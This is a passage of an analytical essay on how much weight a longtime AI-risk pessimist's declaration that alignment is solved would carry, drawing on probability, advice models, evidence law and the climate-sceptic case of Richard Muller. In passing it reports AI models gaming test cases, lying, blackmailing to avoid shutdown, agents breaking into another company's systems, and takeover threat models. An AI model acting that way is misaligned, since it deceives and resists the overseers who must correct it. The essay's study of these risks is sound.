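# If longtime AI risk pessimists declared alignment solved, how much would it prove?

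## What would the declaration have to say, and has any pessimist made it?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. Many researchers call this problem superalignment when the system is more capable than the people overseeing it. Singh explains in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* that people supervising a system much more capable than themselves may be unable to follow its reasoning, judge whether its actions are safe, or notice when it departs from what they wanted.

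Some researchers have warned for years that the companies training the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, may build powerful AI systems before anyone knows how to align them. If the same researchers announced that alignment was solved, they would be contradicting their public record, so many listeners would take the announcement as unusually strong evidence. How strong it would actually be depends first on exactly what they announced.

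### Why some researchers expect catastrophe

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is the bluntest version of the worry. *Wenn jemand sie baut, sterben alle*, an article on the Swiss news site Watson, summarizes its argument step by step. Developers build a modern AI system by feeding data to a huge neural network and adjusting it based on what comes out, rather than by designing each part. Nobody can say exactly why the finished model answers as it does, so nobody can inspect it to find out which goals it has. Training shapes outward behaviour, and goals develop as a by-product. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which "trained" humans to pass on their genes by giving them sexual desire, but humans then invented contraception. Similarly, a model could look obedient in training and behave quite differently in the world.

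The next premise is what researchers call instrumental convergence. Almost any final goal is easier to reach with more resources, more influence and continued existence, so a capable system has reason to seek these whatever its goal. The last premise is that capabilities keep growing. Steady improvement would eventually make the systems more capable than humans, even without a sudden leap.

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a set of three lectures, Paul Christiano (2026) bases a similar fear on how existing models behave. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center and co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training technique that helped make ChatGPT possible. In his account, training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate to get them, and penalizing cheating sometimes trains them to cheat more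 cleverly. He defines an AI takeover as a situation where AI systems decide what happens on Earth and a person trying to stop them would have as little chance as a private citizen against the US military. He puts the odds of a takeover at something like a coin flip if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, but adds that no such number is based on a quantitative model or reference class.

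### Who counts as a longtime pessimist

A longtime pessimist here means a researcher who has publicly held for several years that AI is likely to cause catastrophe unless alignment is solved. Evidence includes how long they have said this publicly, whether they have stated a probability of catastrophe, and whether they have built their career around this concern. The stated probability is the weakest evidence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers routinely give odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more, and someone who says 10% thinks catastrophe is possible but not likely.

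Yudkowsky and Soares are clearly longtime pessimists. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment, and Soares is its president. Both signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Datta (2026) notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of their book, that both thought the statement a severe understatement. Given this record, a percentage estimate of the risk would add little evidence of their pessimism.

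Yoshua Bengio, one of the architects of modern deep learning, is harder to classify as a longtime pessimist, because he has been warning about AI for only several years of a much longer career. Christiano's classification is disputed for another reason. He has worked on alignment for more than a decade, but Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. If he declared alignment solved, he would partly be returning to his older opinion. Zack Korman, a cybersecurity expert, was reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom and worrying about AI doom in 2016 but has since stopped, according to the Doom Debates podcast episode *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*. Because his worry produced no body of public work,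 a later statement from him would have little to contradict.

### Five claims that are easy to confuse

Good news about alignment comes in several strengths, and headlines tend to blur them. From weakest to strongest, roughly:

1. Current models behave well.
2. The problem looks solvable.
3. The risk is lower than I thought.
4. Alignment will come by default, from methods developers already use.
5. Alignment is solved for systems beyond human ability.

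Only the fifth claim means that alignment is solved well enough for the danger from misaligned AI to be over. A solved verdict is a public statement of that claim.

Many people who worry about AI risk accept that current models behave well. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub, called today's models pretty well aligned in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models had also become more aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes that come with greater capability. Such claims can also go out of date quickly. Within months of Barak's post, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Christiano reads that episode as following almost the same course as a takeover attempt.

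A pessimist may sincerely lower their estimate of risk by a large amount and still think a great deal of risk remains. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reported in January that Bengio's new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". In May, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported his warning that the race between companies could bring extinction closer. The two statements are compatible. Estimates also change in response to news about a single technique. In October 2026, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter issue *AI #191* that a new claim about reading the insides of neural networks had substantially lowered his estimate of the difficulty, though he complained that first reactions to the claim were excessive.

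The claim that alignment will come by default is the closest to declaring it solved. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his safety job because he thinks current strategies will suffice, comes close to making that claim. If it is true, the danger will pass, but it is a forecast that depends on conditions, such as slow and continuous progress, that might not hold. Someone who makes it has no results to show for systems that exceed human ability.

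A changed timeline is not one of these steps, though readers easily mistake it for one. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and prominent pessimist, as rethinking his timeline in January 2026. Expecting catastrophe later does not mean expecting to avoid it. By November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #194*, Kokotajlo's baseline scenario had AI rapidly improving itself in 2027.

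### Jan Leike's post of January 2026

A researcher can be optimistic about alignment without declaring it solved. In January 2026, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, published a post titled *Alignment is not solved*, with a subtitle adding that the problem increasingly looks solvable.

Leike had been nervous earlier in 2025 because developers were scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does. People had long feared that such training would produce models that act independently, acquire goals nobody intended and hide them. Some early results pointed that way. One Claude model gamed its test cases, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of the early models would blackmail people to avoid being shut off. Leike wrote an internal memo about his worries and now says it did not age well.

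Much of Leike's case rests on automated auditing. An AI agent receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. Another model then grades the transcript. Anthropic's late September 2025 model did much better on this measure than its May models, and its late November model did better still. Models might behave well because they recognise a test. Leike's team examined the model's internals to estimate that effect, and removed a dataset that had made one model more test-aware. The final model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned. He concludes that test awareness played a fairly minor part, at least at Anthropic. He was more struck by how well simple remedies worked. Adding some training material reduced blackmail and similar conduct by models acting on their own to essentially zero.

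Leike thinks people next need only build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, which is easier than aligning a superintelligence themselves. Humans can still read and understand work at that level, and if they could in principle find out how to align a superintelligence, so could the model. He thinks such a model is close, because Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of its transcript reading.

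He qualifies all this heavily. Researchers are still working "on easy mode", he writes, because they can understand what the models produce. Once they cannot, improving a model would be like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. He calls this the hard problem and says it remains unsolved. His team spent a good part of 2025 on tasks without clear right answers and had made little progress on them, and alignment research is such a task.

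Some critics of the plan to hand the work to AI share much of Leike's optimism about current models. Barak does not think present alignment is good enough for an automated researcher to take over the work. He expects what remains to need many rounds of experiment, while companies keep putting AI to riskier uses. A commenter under Leike's post objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model, or of a few related ones, would tend to make the same mistakes and miss them when checking each other. Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times, but replication by similar models does not obviously answer that objection.

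Leike was already optimistic before his 2026 post, which says he first wrote about his optimism in 2022. In 2023, while co-leading a team at OpenAI, he said on the AXRP podcast (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023) that the team's goal was to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027, and on another podcast, 80,000 Hours, that the approach was "pretty likely going to work". Since the post's optimism was to be expected from him, its admission that the hard problem is unsolved is perhaps more informative.

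### What a solved verdict would have to contain

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, which quotes Leike's post, explains why the mood had improved and why that was not enough. In 2019, when the most impressive AI systems taught themselves games by trial and error, leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever learn human values. Language models have since learned a good deal about those values from human writing. Progress was also gradual, so researchers could correct their mistakes, whereas many had feared they would get only one attempt. Neither development shows how to align systems well beyond human ability. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that much of the current approach starts to break down for such systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects trouble when systems become more powerful than humans, because they could then do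 many more things, including hiding their actions.

So the declaration has to say that a method for aligning those systems already exists, and that there is good reason to trust it at that level. It also has to say that companies will use the method. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, believes that safe AI is possible but that companies will not deliver it without regulation, since they would have to make their systems millions of times safer. Greenblatt thinks that misalignment risk could fall to 7% if there were the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. A researcher could therefore believe that a working method exists and still expect disaster because a company in a hurry skipped it.

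A pessimist could declare alignment solved and still worry that people would misuse obedient AI systems. Leike points out that it would be easy to make an equally capable but malicious version of Claude.

### The record up to December 2026

About five searches of news and forums on 4 December 2026 found no longtime pessimist who had declared alignment solved. A check this small could miss a podcast remark or an obscure post, but such a declaration from a well-known pessimist would probably have spread widely.

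The recent statements found were mostly still pessimistic. In September, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res [Soares's forum name] and Sabien, 2026) marked a year since the book of the same name by offering free copies and recounting the summer's incidents. In November, Christiano spoke of a high risk of takeover within three years, and *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarised his view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz saw a substantial risk of passing the point of no return in 2027. The developers weren't claiming success either. Singh quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as believing that no lab had solved alignment to a sufficient degree.

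The closest statements came from people who are not longtime pessimists, or claimed less than that alignment is solved. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, treats alignment as a process already under way, but Richard Hanania is a political commentator with no long record of pessimism about AI. Snider (2026), in the forum post *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, argues that AI's success on a famous mathematical problem should not raise anyone's estimate of doom, a much weaker claim than that the danger has passed. Korman expects security failures to give humanity chances to learn and fight back. He is betting that humanity can recover from misaligned AI, and leaves open whether alignment itself will be solved.

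### Testimony as evidence

Most people cannot check alignment research for themselves, so if a pessimist declared alignment solved, they would be relying on that person's testimony. The declaration would be useful evidence if the pessimist would be likely to make it when alignment was solved and unlikely to make it otherwise.

How much a declaration that alignment is solved would prove depends on two probabilities. The detection rate is the probability that a given person would declare alignment solved if it were. The false-verdict rate is the probability that the same person would declare it solved if it were not. The declaration carries weight when the detection rate is well above the false-verdict rate, and none when the two are equal, however eminent the speaker.

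The detection rate also affects how much silence proves. If Yudkowsky would declare alignment solved soon after a real solution appeared, the fact that he had not done so by December 2026 is some evidence that there was no solution. It is very little evidence if he would doubt a real solution for years.

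## Why would a verdict against one's own record be stronger evidence?

Someone who wrongly announces that alignment is solved may be insincere or mistaken. A pessimist's public record seems to offer some protection against both. People seldom say false things that harm them, so a pessimist who contradicts years of their own warnings probably means it. Pessimists are also hard to convince, so whatever finally convinced one was probably strong evidence. Listeners tend to treat these two arguments as one, although they fail in different circumstances and the second gives most of the reason to put extra weight on a pessimist's verdict.

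### A worked example

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that alignment is solved, and an optimist and a pessimist are both investigating. The optimist has a detection rate of 90% and a false-verdict rate of 45%. The pessimist has a detection rate of 30% and a false-verdict rate of 1%. These numbers, and those in the variations below, are illustrative. Nobody could have measured them, because no longtime pessimist is on record declaring alignment solved.

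Across 1,000 situations like the listener's, alignment would be solved in 100 and unsolved in 900. The optimist would declare it solved in 90 of the 100 and 405 of the 900, so 18% of the optimist's 495 declarations would be right. The pessimist would declare it solved in 30 of the 100 and 9 of the 900, so 77% of the pessimist's 39 declarations would be right. The optimist's declaration should therefore raise the listener's confidence that alignment is solved from 10% to 18%, and the pessimist's should raise it to 77%.

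The likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-verdict rate, makes this calculation shorter. A yes verdict multiplies the listener's odds by this ratio, which is 2 for the optimist and 30 for the pessimist. If the listener starts with a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, the optimist's yes raises the odds to 2 to 9 and the pessimist's raises them to 30 to 9.

The pessimist is the worse of the two at noticing success, and would miss a real solution 70% of the time. The verdict is strong evidence almost entirely because the pessimist would wrongly declare alignment solved only 1% of the time. If that rate were 3%, the listener would end up only 53% confident that alignment is solved.

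Silence, however, is much stronger evidence that alignment is unsolved when it comes from the optimist. The pessimist says nothing in 961 of the 1,000 situations, and alignment is solved in 70 of those, so the pessimist's silence lowers the listener's estimate of the chance that alignment is solved only from 10% to about 7%. The optimist says nothing in 505 situations, and alignment is solved in just 10 of those, so the optimist's silence lowers the estimate to about 2%.

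### People seldom say falsely what harms them

American courts rely on a version of the argument about honesty. They normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the trial that someone offers as proof of what it asserts, because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for statements against interest. As amended through December 2024, the rule applies when the speaker cannot testify and the statement was so damaging to their financial or property interests or legal claims, or so likely to expose them to civil or criminal liability, that a reasonable person in their position would have made it only if they believed it. If the statement exposed the speaker to criminal liability and someone offers it in a criminal case, other circumstances must also support it. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Rule 804* explain that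 people do not make damaging statements about themselves "unless satisfied for good reason that they are true".

A pessimist who runs an organisation that raises money to prevent an AI catastrophe might lose donors by declaring alignment solved. Most pessimists, though, would mainly risk embarrassment, and American lawmakers have disagreed about whether embarrassment keeps people honest. The Supreme Court's draft of the federal rule on statements against interest also covered statements that could make the speaker an object of "hatred, ridicule, or disgrace", and the drafters thought fear of such reactions was as strong a motive as money. A House committee deleted those words because it thought such statements were not reliable enough. The Senate committee accepted the deletion but noted that the broader rule had considerable support. New Jersey's courts, by contrast, apply a state rule that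 includes statements against a person's "social interest". It is also uncertain whether people who publicly change their minds lose standing at all.

The strength of this evidence also depends on the audience. The drafters point out that a man in custody who admits a crime and names an accomplice may be trying to curry favour with the police, but the same words to an acquaintance would easily count as a statement against interest. Similarly, a pessimist who loses old friends by declaring alignment solved might please new ones.

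*Williamson v. United States* (1994) shows that an admission that harms the speaker doesn't make the rest of what the speaker says more credible. Police had found cocaine in a car that Reginald Harris was driving. Harris admitted transporting it but said it belonged to a man named Williamson, then refused to testify at Williamson's trial. The trial court let an agent repeat everything Harris had told him. The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back because nobody had checked which parts of the confession were really against Harris's interest. Blaming Williamson had done Harris little harm and might even have earned him a shorter sentence. Justice O'Connor added that one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth, especially self-incriminating truth.

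A pessimist's declaration would combine two similar kinds of claim. "I was wrong about how hard this would be" is an admission against interest, but listeners need to know whether "This method will control systems more capable than we are" is true, and saying that may do no further harm to the speaker's reputation. Even the admission might be fairly easy to make. Longtime pessimists have said that catastrophe is likely *unless* alignment is solved, so they could present a solution as the happy end to a danger they had been right to warn about. Some might find that easier than admitting that they had exaggerated the danger.

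Historians of early Christianity use a similar tool, the criterion of embarrassment. Bible Odyssey's *Criterion of Embarrassment* quotes the scholar John P. Meier, who applied it to material that "would have embarrassed or created difficulty for the early Church". Jesus's followers were unlikely to invent such material, so it probably reports something that happened. One example is Mark's story that Jesus needed two attempts to heal a blind man with saliva. Critics reply that Mark may not have found the story embarrassing. He seems to use the man's gradual healing to represent the disciples, who also come to understand gradually.

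Meier's main example was the baptism of Jesus by John the Baptist. Vridar's *Right for the wrong reasons* (2013), a blog post, objects that the early Church consisted of factions that disagreed with one another, so there was no single Church to embarrass. It adds that the Gospel of John leaves the baptism out, so writers could evidently omit what they disliked. The post contrasts Meier's method with that of Jan Vansina, who watched storytellers for signs of embarrassment and compared their stories with independent records. A blog carries little authority in biblical scholarship, but the demand for outside evidence is reasonable, and it also applies to AI researchers. Listeners would need to know how embarrassing the declaration was for the speaker at the time, among the people whose opinion the speaker cared about. A declaration that would have humiliated a pessimist in 2023 might be unremarkable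 later if most of their colleagues had already changed their minds.

At most, the argument about honesty proves that the speaker is sincere. That is worth knowing, but it does not distinguish the two researchers in the worked example. The optimist could be sincere and still have a false-verdict rate of 45% because they are too easily convinced.

### A person disposed to say no needs more evidence

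The political scientist Randall Calvert (1985) studied how a rational decision maker should use advice that may be wrong. In *The value of biased information*, he showed that under reasonable conditions it is better to consult a like-minded adviser than one who is neutral or who will challenge the decision maker's leanings. This holds even if biased advice is no easier to get than other advice and is not valued for its own sake.

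In the worked example, suppose the listener is an official who will lift restrictions on AI development only if she is more than 50% confident that alignment is solved. She starts at 10%. A yes from the optimist would raise her confidence only to 18%, so she would keep the restrictions whatever the optimist said, and asking would be a waste of time. The pessimist shares her doubts, but a yes from the pessimist would raise her confidence to 77% and change her decision.

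Another official starts out 90% sure and wants to be at least 80% sure before lifting the restrictions. If the pessimist stays silent, the official's confidence falls only to 86% and he still lifts them. If the optimist stays silent, it falls to 62% and he keeps them in place. Each official learns most from the adviser who shares his leaning, because that adviser can surprise him by going against it.

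In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applied Calvert's model to foreign policy and to three historical decisions. Myers argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a policy's harmful consequences beforehand, in a way that neutral advice cannot. A neutral adviser will oppose a slightly bad plan as well as a disastrous one, so the leader cannot tell from the objection how bad the plan is, whereas an adviser who usually likes such plans will object only to a very bad one. In George W. Bush's administration, for example, Colin Powell opposed the Iraq War and Donald Rumsfeld supported it. On Myers's reasoning, a warning from Rumsfeld would have been more alarming than one from Powell. A pessimist's verdict that alignment is solved is the reverse case, in which someone who usually says no unexpectedly says yes.

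Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, turned Calvert's model into a game in which the adviser chooses what to say with an eye to the result. A policy maker is considering a project. Part of its value, ε, is the same for everyone and is equally likely to lie anywhere between −t and t, but only the adviser can see it. The adviser also has a personal leaning, a, which everyone knows. It is positive if the adviser likes the project and negative if not. The adviser gains a + ε if the project goes ahead and nothing otherwise, so the adviser recommends it whenever ε is greater than −a. Anyone who hears a yes can therefore conclude that ε lies between −a and t, and on average it will be halfway between them:

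E(ε | yes) = ½(t − a)

A yes is stronger evidence when a is lower. Suppose t is 10. An adviser who likes the project (a = 5) recommends it 75% of the time, and the average ε behind a yes is 2.5. An adviser who dislikes it (a = −5) recommends it only 25% of the time, but the average ε is then 7.5. When they say no, the average ε is −7.5 for the first adviser and only −2.5 for the second, so here too the sceptic's refusal is weak evidence.

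The effect disappears when the adviser is too biased. An adviser with a = −12 would lose from the project even if ε were 10, so this adviser always wants the policy maker to reject it. The policy maker therefore learns nothing from the advice and should ignore it.

Letterie and Swank also considered a policy maker who must persuade a sceptical parliament. She does best to choose an adviser whose leanings are closer to the parliament's, even though she would learn more from one who shares her own. By the same logic, anyone who wants to reassure a sceptical public about AI has good reason to look for a pessimist to do it.

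### How much evidence a pessimist would need

Most of these models describe advisers whose goals differ from the decision maker's. Longtime pessimists mostly share their listeners' goal of survival but disagree with them about how likely it is. The argument about thresholds still works when the difference is in beliefs, and this version is easy to express as odds.

Suppose every researcher waits until they are 95% confident, or at odds of 19 to 1, before declaring alignment solved. A researcher who starts at 50%, or even odds, needs evidence that is 19 times as likely to turn up if alignment is solved as if it is not. A pessimist who starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, needs evidence that is 19 × 19, or 361, times as likely. An optimist who starts at 90% needs evidence that is only about twice as likely.

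A listener who starts out 10% confident that alignment is solved would end up at about 98% if they could accept the pessimist's evidence at face value. The evidence that convinced the neutral researcher would bring them to about 68%.

The worked example gives the pessimist a likelihood ratio of only 30 because the 361 to 1 figure is the pessimist's own judgement of the evidence, which could be wrong. If that judgement were perfect, a pessimist with a detection rate of 30% would have a false-verdict rate below 0.1%. The example assumes 1%, more than ten times as much, because people misread evidence, trust results that later turn out to be wrong and overlook flaws in their own reasoning. The true rate may be higher than 1%.

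### New evidence or new starting assumptions

All this assumes that the pessimist started with a prior of 5% and moved to 95% because of the evidence, but people can also reach 95% by changing their prior.

Suppose a pessimist has always thought that training would very probably give AI systems dangerous goals. On reflection, and without seeing any new result, the pessimist decides that the chance of avoiding this should have started at 90% rather than 5%. Some mildly encouraging experiments then roughly double the odds, which brings the pessimist to 95%. The announcement sounds the same as it would have if the evidence had been overwhelming. But the new assumption multiplied the odds by 171 and the experiments only by about 2, out of a total factor of 361, so the listener has in effect heard the verdict of someone who started out optimistic.

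In Letterie and Swank's terms, the adviser's leaning has changed from negative to positive, but the audience still assumes it is negative. Letterie and Swank's model assumes that everyone knows the adviser's leaning, but the audience infers a longtime pessimist's leaning from a public record of past views.

The pessimist may still have good reasons for changing their starting assumptions. They may have met a new argument, and a good argument should move other people too. But listeners can examine the argument for themselves, and if it is already well known, they may have taken account of it. They should not also apply a factor of 361 for experimental evidence that does not exist. Listeners who were at 10% largely because they trusted the pessimist's earlier warnings have a further reason to update, since they have lost part of their reason for being so low.

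The verdict would be stronger evidence if the pessimist could name the results that changed their mind and say what they would have expected to see if alignment were still unsolved. An answer such as "I came to see the whole problem differently" should count for much less.

### A 5% chance of saying it anyway

The main objection to giving a pessimist's verdict special weight is that something unrelated to the truth might have produced it. The pessimist might have given in to social pressure, grown used to a well-paid job, or talked for months with a very persuasive AI system. Suppose there is a 5% chance that something like this would make the pessimist say "solved" whether or not alignment was solved. The other 95% of the time, the pessimist behaves as in the worked example.

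If alignment is solved, the chance of a solved verdict is now 5% plus 95% of 30%, which is 33.5%. If it is not solved, the chance is 5% plus 95% of 1%, which is just under 6%. The likelihood ratio falls from 30 to about 5.6, and the listener who would have reached 77% reaches only about 38%. The same 5% chance would lower the optimist's ratio only from 2 to about 1.9. It weakens the pessimist's verdict much more because it is five times the pessimist's false-verdict rate of 1%.

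| Chance that the pessimist would say "solved" whatever the truth | Likelihood ratio | Listener moves from 10% to |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 77% |
| 0.1% | 27 | 75% |
| 1% | 15 | 63% |
| 5% | 5.6 | 38% |
| 10% | 3.4 | 27% |
| 20% | 2.1 | 19% |

The chance has to be below about 2.6% for this listener to end up thinking that alignment is more likely solved than not. At roughly 20%, the pessimist's verdict is only slightly stronger evidence than the optimist's.

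Such an unlikely failure matters so much because sincere, well-founded verdicts of "solved" from this pessimist are also rare. Before the pessimist speaks, there is a 5% chance that something has corrupted their judgement. Once they have said "solved", that chance rises to about 57%, because a corrupted pessimist always says it and an uncorrupted one hardly ever does. The verdict is impressive because it is surprising, but the surprise is also a reason to suspect that something has gone wrong with the speaker.

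A more demanding pessimist would not solve the problem. Even one whose judgement was perfect when uncorrupted would give a false verdict 5% of the time, given the same 5% chance of corruption. The ratio could not exceed 20, nor could the listener's confidence that alignment is solved exceed 69%. After a certain point, it is more useful to find out whether something has influenced the speaker than to find a more demanding one.

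Rasmusen studied a related case, in which someone who wants to persuade a listener can secretly bribe an expert, and the listener might find out. A listener who knows about the bribe ignores the expert. In the worked example, a listener who learns that the pessimist would have said "solved" in any case should go back to 10%, one who can rule this out should go up to 77%, and one who cannot tell should end up at 38%.

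That kind of influence doesn't change what the listener can infer from a pessimist's silence. A pessimist under it would have said "solved" whatever the truth, so a silent pessimist is not under it, and the listener's estimate still moves to about 7%.

Nobody knows whether 5% is realistic, but it does not seem unreasonably high for a person whose job, friends and surroundings may all change over several years. The figure also applies to one person the listener has picked in advance. If the listener waits for any one of many pessimists to speak, the chance that at least one of them errs is larger.

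### Known bias is not expertise

A record of pessimism shows which way a person leans, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they can tell a solved problem from an unsolved one. Letterie and Swank assume that all advisers are equally competent and can see the true value of ε, so a yes from a reluctant adviser must be informative. Real advisers differ in what they know, and *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) treats bias and competence as separate qualities. In its model, a leader can choose between a well-informed adviser with a large bias and a less informed one whose views are closer to the leader's. If the well-informed adviser's bias becomes too large, that adviser stops reporting truthfully and the leader does better with the other.

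A stubborn pessimist might never declare alignment solved, whatever the evidence, and then listeners would learn nothing from their silence. A pessimist who thought any good news would make people complacent might also keep quiet about a real solution. Their reluctance would lower the chance that a real solution is announced without making an announcement any less reliable, but listeners could wait a very long time for one.

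A careless pessimist is a more serious problem because they do declare alignment solved. Suppose someone has warned about AI for fifteen years, mostly on general grounds, but cannot follow the technical work closely, and an impressive demonstration wins them over. If they would say "solved" 30% of the time when it was true and 15% when it was not, their likelihood ratio would be 2, the same as the optimist's, despite their fifteen years of warnings.

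A verdict's rarity alone doesn't make it evidence. If someone drew verdicts from a hat in which one slip in a hundred was marked "solved", drawing that slip would surprise everyone, but a listener who started at 10% should stay at exactly 10%. A rare yes carries weight only if it comes from someone who follows the evidence and understands it.

Committed doubters may look harder for evidence than other people do. Migrow and colleagues cite a 2009 model by Che and Kartik in which an adviser who starts with a different opinion from the leader's may put more effort into finding and disclosing evidence that the leader can check. A pessimist who had spent years looking for flaws in alignment proposals, and had found real ones, would be a better judge than someone who had only expressed alarm. Some pessimists also respond to good news. Mowshowitz's change of estimate in October 2026 suggests that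 he is not so stubborn that his silence would be worthless as evidence, but whether he was right to change it depends on whether the claim behind the change is true.

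## What did famous changes of side in other disputes prove?

No longtime pessimist has yet declared alignment solved, so the nearest evidence comes from people who changed sides in other public disputes, some of them long enough ago to judge. Four well-known cases are the physicist Richard Muller on climate change, the campaigner Mark Lynas on genetically modified crops, the philosopher Antony Flew on God, and the former Greenpeace activist Patrick Moore on nuclear power and climate. For each, it helps to ask whether the person had really been an opponent, what evidence changed their mind, who paid them or stood to gain, and whether the new position held up on grounds unrelated to the person.

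### Richard Muller and the temperature record

In *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic* (2012), a New York Times article, Muller called himself "a converted skeptic". Three years earlier, he wrote, problems he had found in climate studies made him doubt that global warming existed. He and his daughter Elizabeth founded a research group, Berkeley Earth, to check the land temperature record. In 2011 he concluded that the warming was real and that earlier estimates of its rate were correct. In the 2012 article he added that humans were almost entirely the cause.

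Berkeley Earth had examined the critics' complaints one at a time. Critics said that cities had grown up around many thermometers, that others stood next to buildings or heat sources, that researchers had used only a small part of the available data, and that they had adjusted what they used. Berkeley Earth used more than 36,000 stations, while the monthly collection that the other main groups mostly used had about 7,000. It repeated the analysis with rural stations alone and compared well-placed stations with badly placed ones. Where a station's readings jumped abruptly, perhaps because someone had moved the thermometer, a program split the record in two and treated the pieces as separate stations. None of the suspected biases made much difference. Land temperatures had risen by about 1.5°F over the previous 50 years and 2.5°F over the previous 250.

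The evidence that humans were to blame was less direct. Muller's team compared the temperature curve with several others, including solar activity and world population, and carbon dioxide fitted best by far. He conceded that a good fit doesn't prove causation, though he thought any rival explanation would have to fit equally well. Even so, his conclusion went further than the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, which had attributed only most of the previous 50 years' warming to humans.

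Muller was probably never much of an opponent. In *Medieval Global Warming* (2003), a magazine column, he attacked the "hockey stick", a famous graph showing nine centuries of steady temperatures followed by a sharp rise, but he also wrote that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would probably prove "the greatest pollutant of human history". When the host of NPR's *Scientists Often Pigeonholed By Political Debates* (2011) asked whether it was accurate to call him a climate change sceptic, he answered, "I don't think so", and said that people had misclassified his group because it listened to sceptics. He gave a similar answer in Scientific American's *I Stick to Science*, which described him as already convinced that climate change was real and probably caused in part by humans. He also told a reporter for the Earth Island Institute that he had never denied the warming.

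A year after refusing the label, Muller put it in the first line of his article. According to a commentary that Curry (2012) posted on her climate blog, he knowingly shaped the story to sound like a conversion on the road to Damascus. A kinder reading draws on a 2017 interview, quoted by Appell (2017), in which Muller said he had been a sceptic because the IPCC was not adequately addressing five major issues. He may have distrusted the published measurements and still expected better ones to show warming. In that case, he never thought warming very unlikely, and persuading him took much weaker evidence than his phrase "total turnaround" suggests.

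If anything, his funding makes the result more credible. *Financial Support* (2012), a copy of the group's donor page from that summer, lists $150,000 from the Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation, about a third of the donations for the first phase. Charles Koch's fortune comes partly from oil, so people expected his foundation to prefer a different result. A fund created by Bill Gates gave $100,000. The Charles Koch Foundation's *Foundation Statement on Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature Project* (2017) says that the people the foundation funds have full control of their findings, and this finding gives no reason to doubt that. A later version of the donor page, Berkeley Earth's *Financial Support*, lists the foundation of a natural gas trade association, which had a clearer reason to welcome the result because Berkeley Earth promotes gas as a cleaner bridge away from other fuels. That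 is a reason for caution about the group's advice on energy, but it does little to explain a temperature record whose data and programs anyone can download.

The temperature result has held up, and would have without Muller. James Hansen, who ran NASA's temperature analysis, had welcomed the project because he expected it to reach the same answer as his own group. When it did, the climate scientists at RealClimate (2011) listed several earlier confirmations, including a National Academy of Sciences study that had called the warming "undoubtedly real". They thought the new work was newsworthy only because people saw Muller as an outsider. For anyone who already knew the other studies, Muller's project added another careful check by a different method.

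Carbon Brief's *State of the climate* includes Berkeley Earth's record among eight global temperature datasets for 2025. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, combines the eight to estimate that 2025 was 1.44°C warmer than the late nineteenth century. Berkeley Earth's *Global Temperature Report for 2025* gives the same figure, which is partly to be expected because WMO's estimate includes Berkeley Earth's data. But each of the eight datasets ranks 2023, 2024 and 2025 as the three warmest years. These comparisons don't test Muller's stronger claim about the cause of the warming.

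### Anthony Watts's promise

Anthony Watts, a former television weatherman who runs a blog popular with climate sceptics, had done more than anyone to publicise the problem of badly placed thermometers. He organised volunteers who photographed over 1,000 American weather stations. In March 2011 he visited Muller's team and, according to Carbon Brief, helped it choose stations. On 6 March he wrote that he was ready to accept "whatever result they produce, even if it proves my premise wrong", as quoted by Skeptical Science, a site that rebuts climate sceptics.

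On 31 March, Muller told a US House committee that his preliminary results agreed with earlier records. Republicans had invited him, and many people had expected him to say the opposite. Watts dismissed the hearing as political theatre. When the group released its full papers in October, Watts ran a headline saying that the project "puts PR before peer review" (Kloor 2011, *Climate Wattage*). He also called the early release "troubling" (Morello 2011, *Koch-backed research effort finds Earth is warming*).

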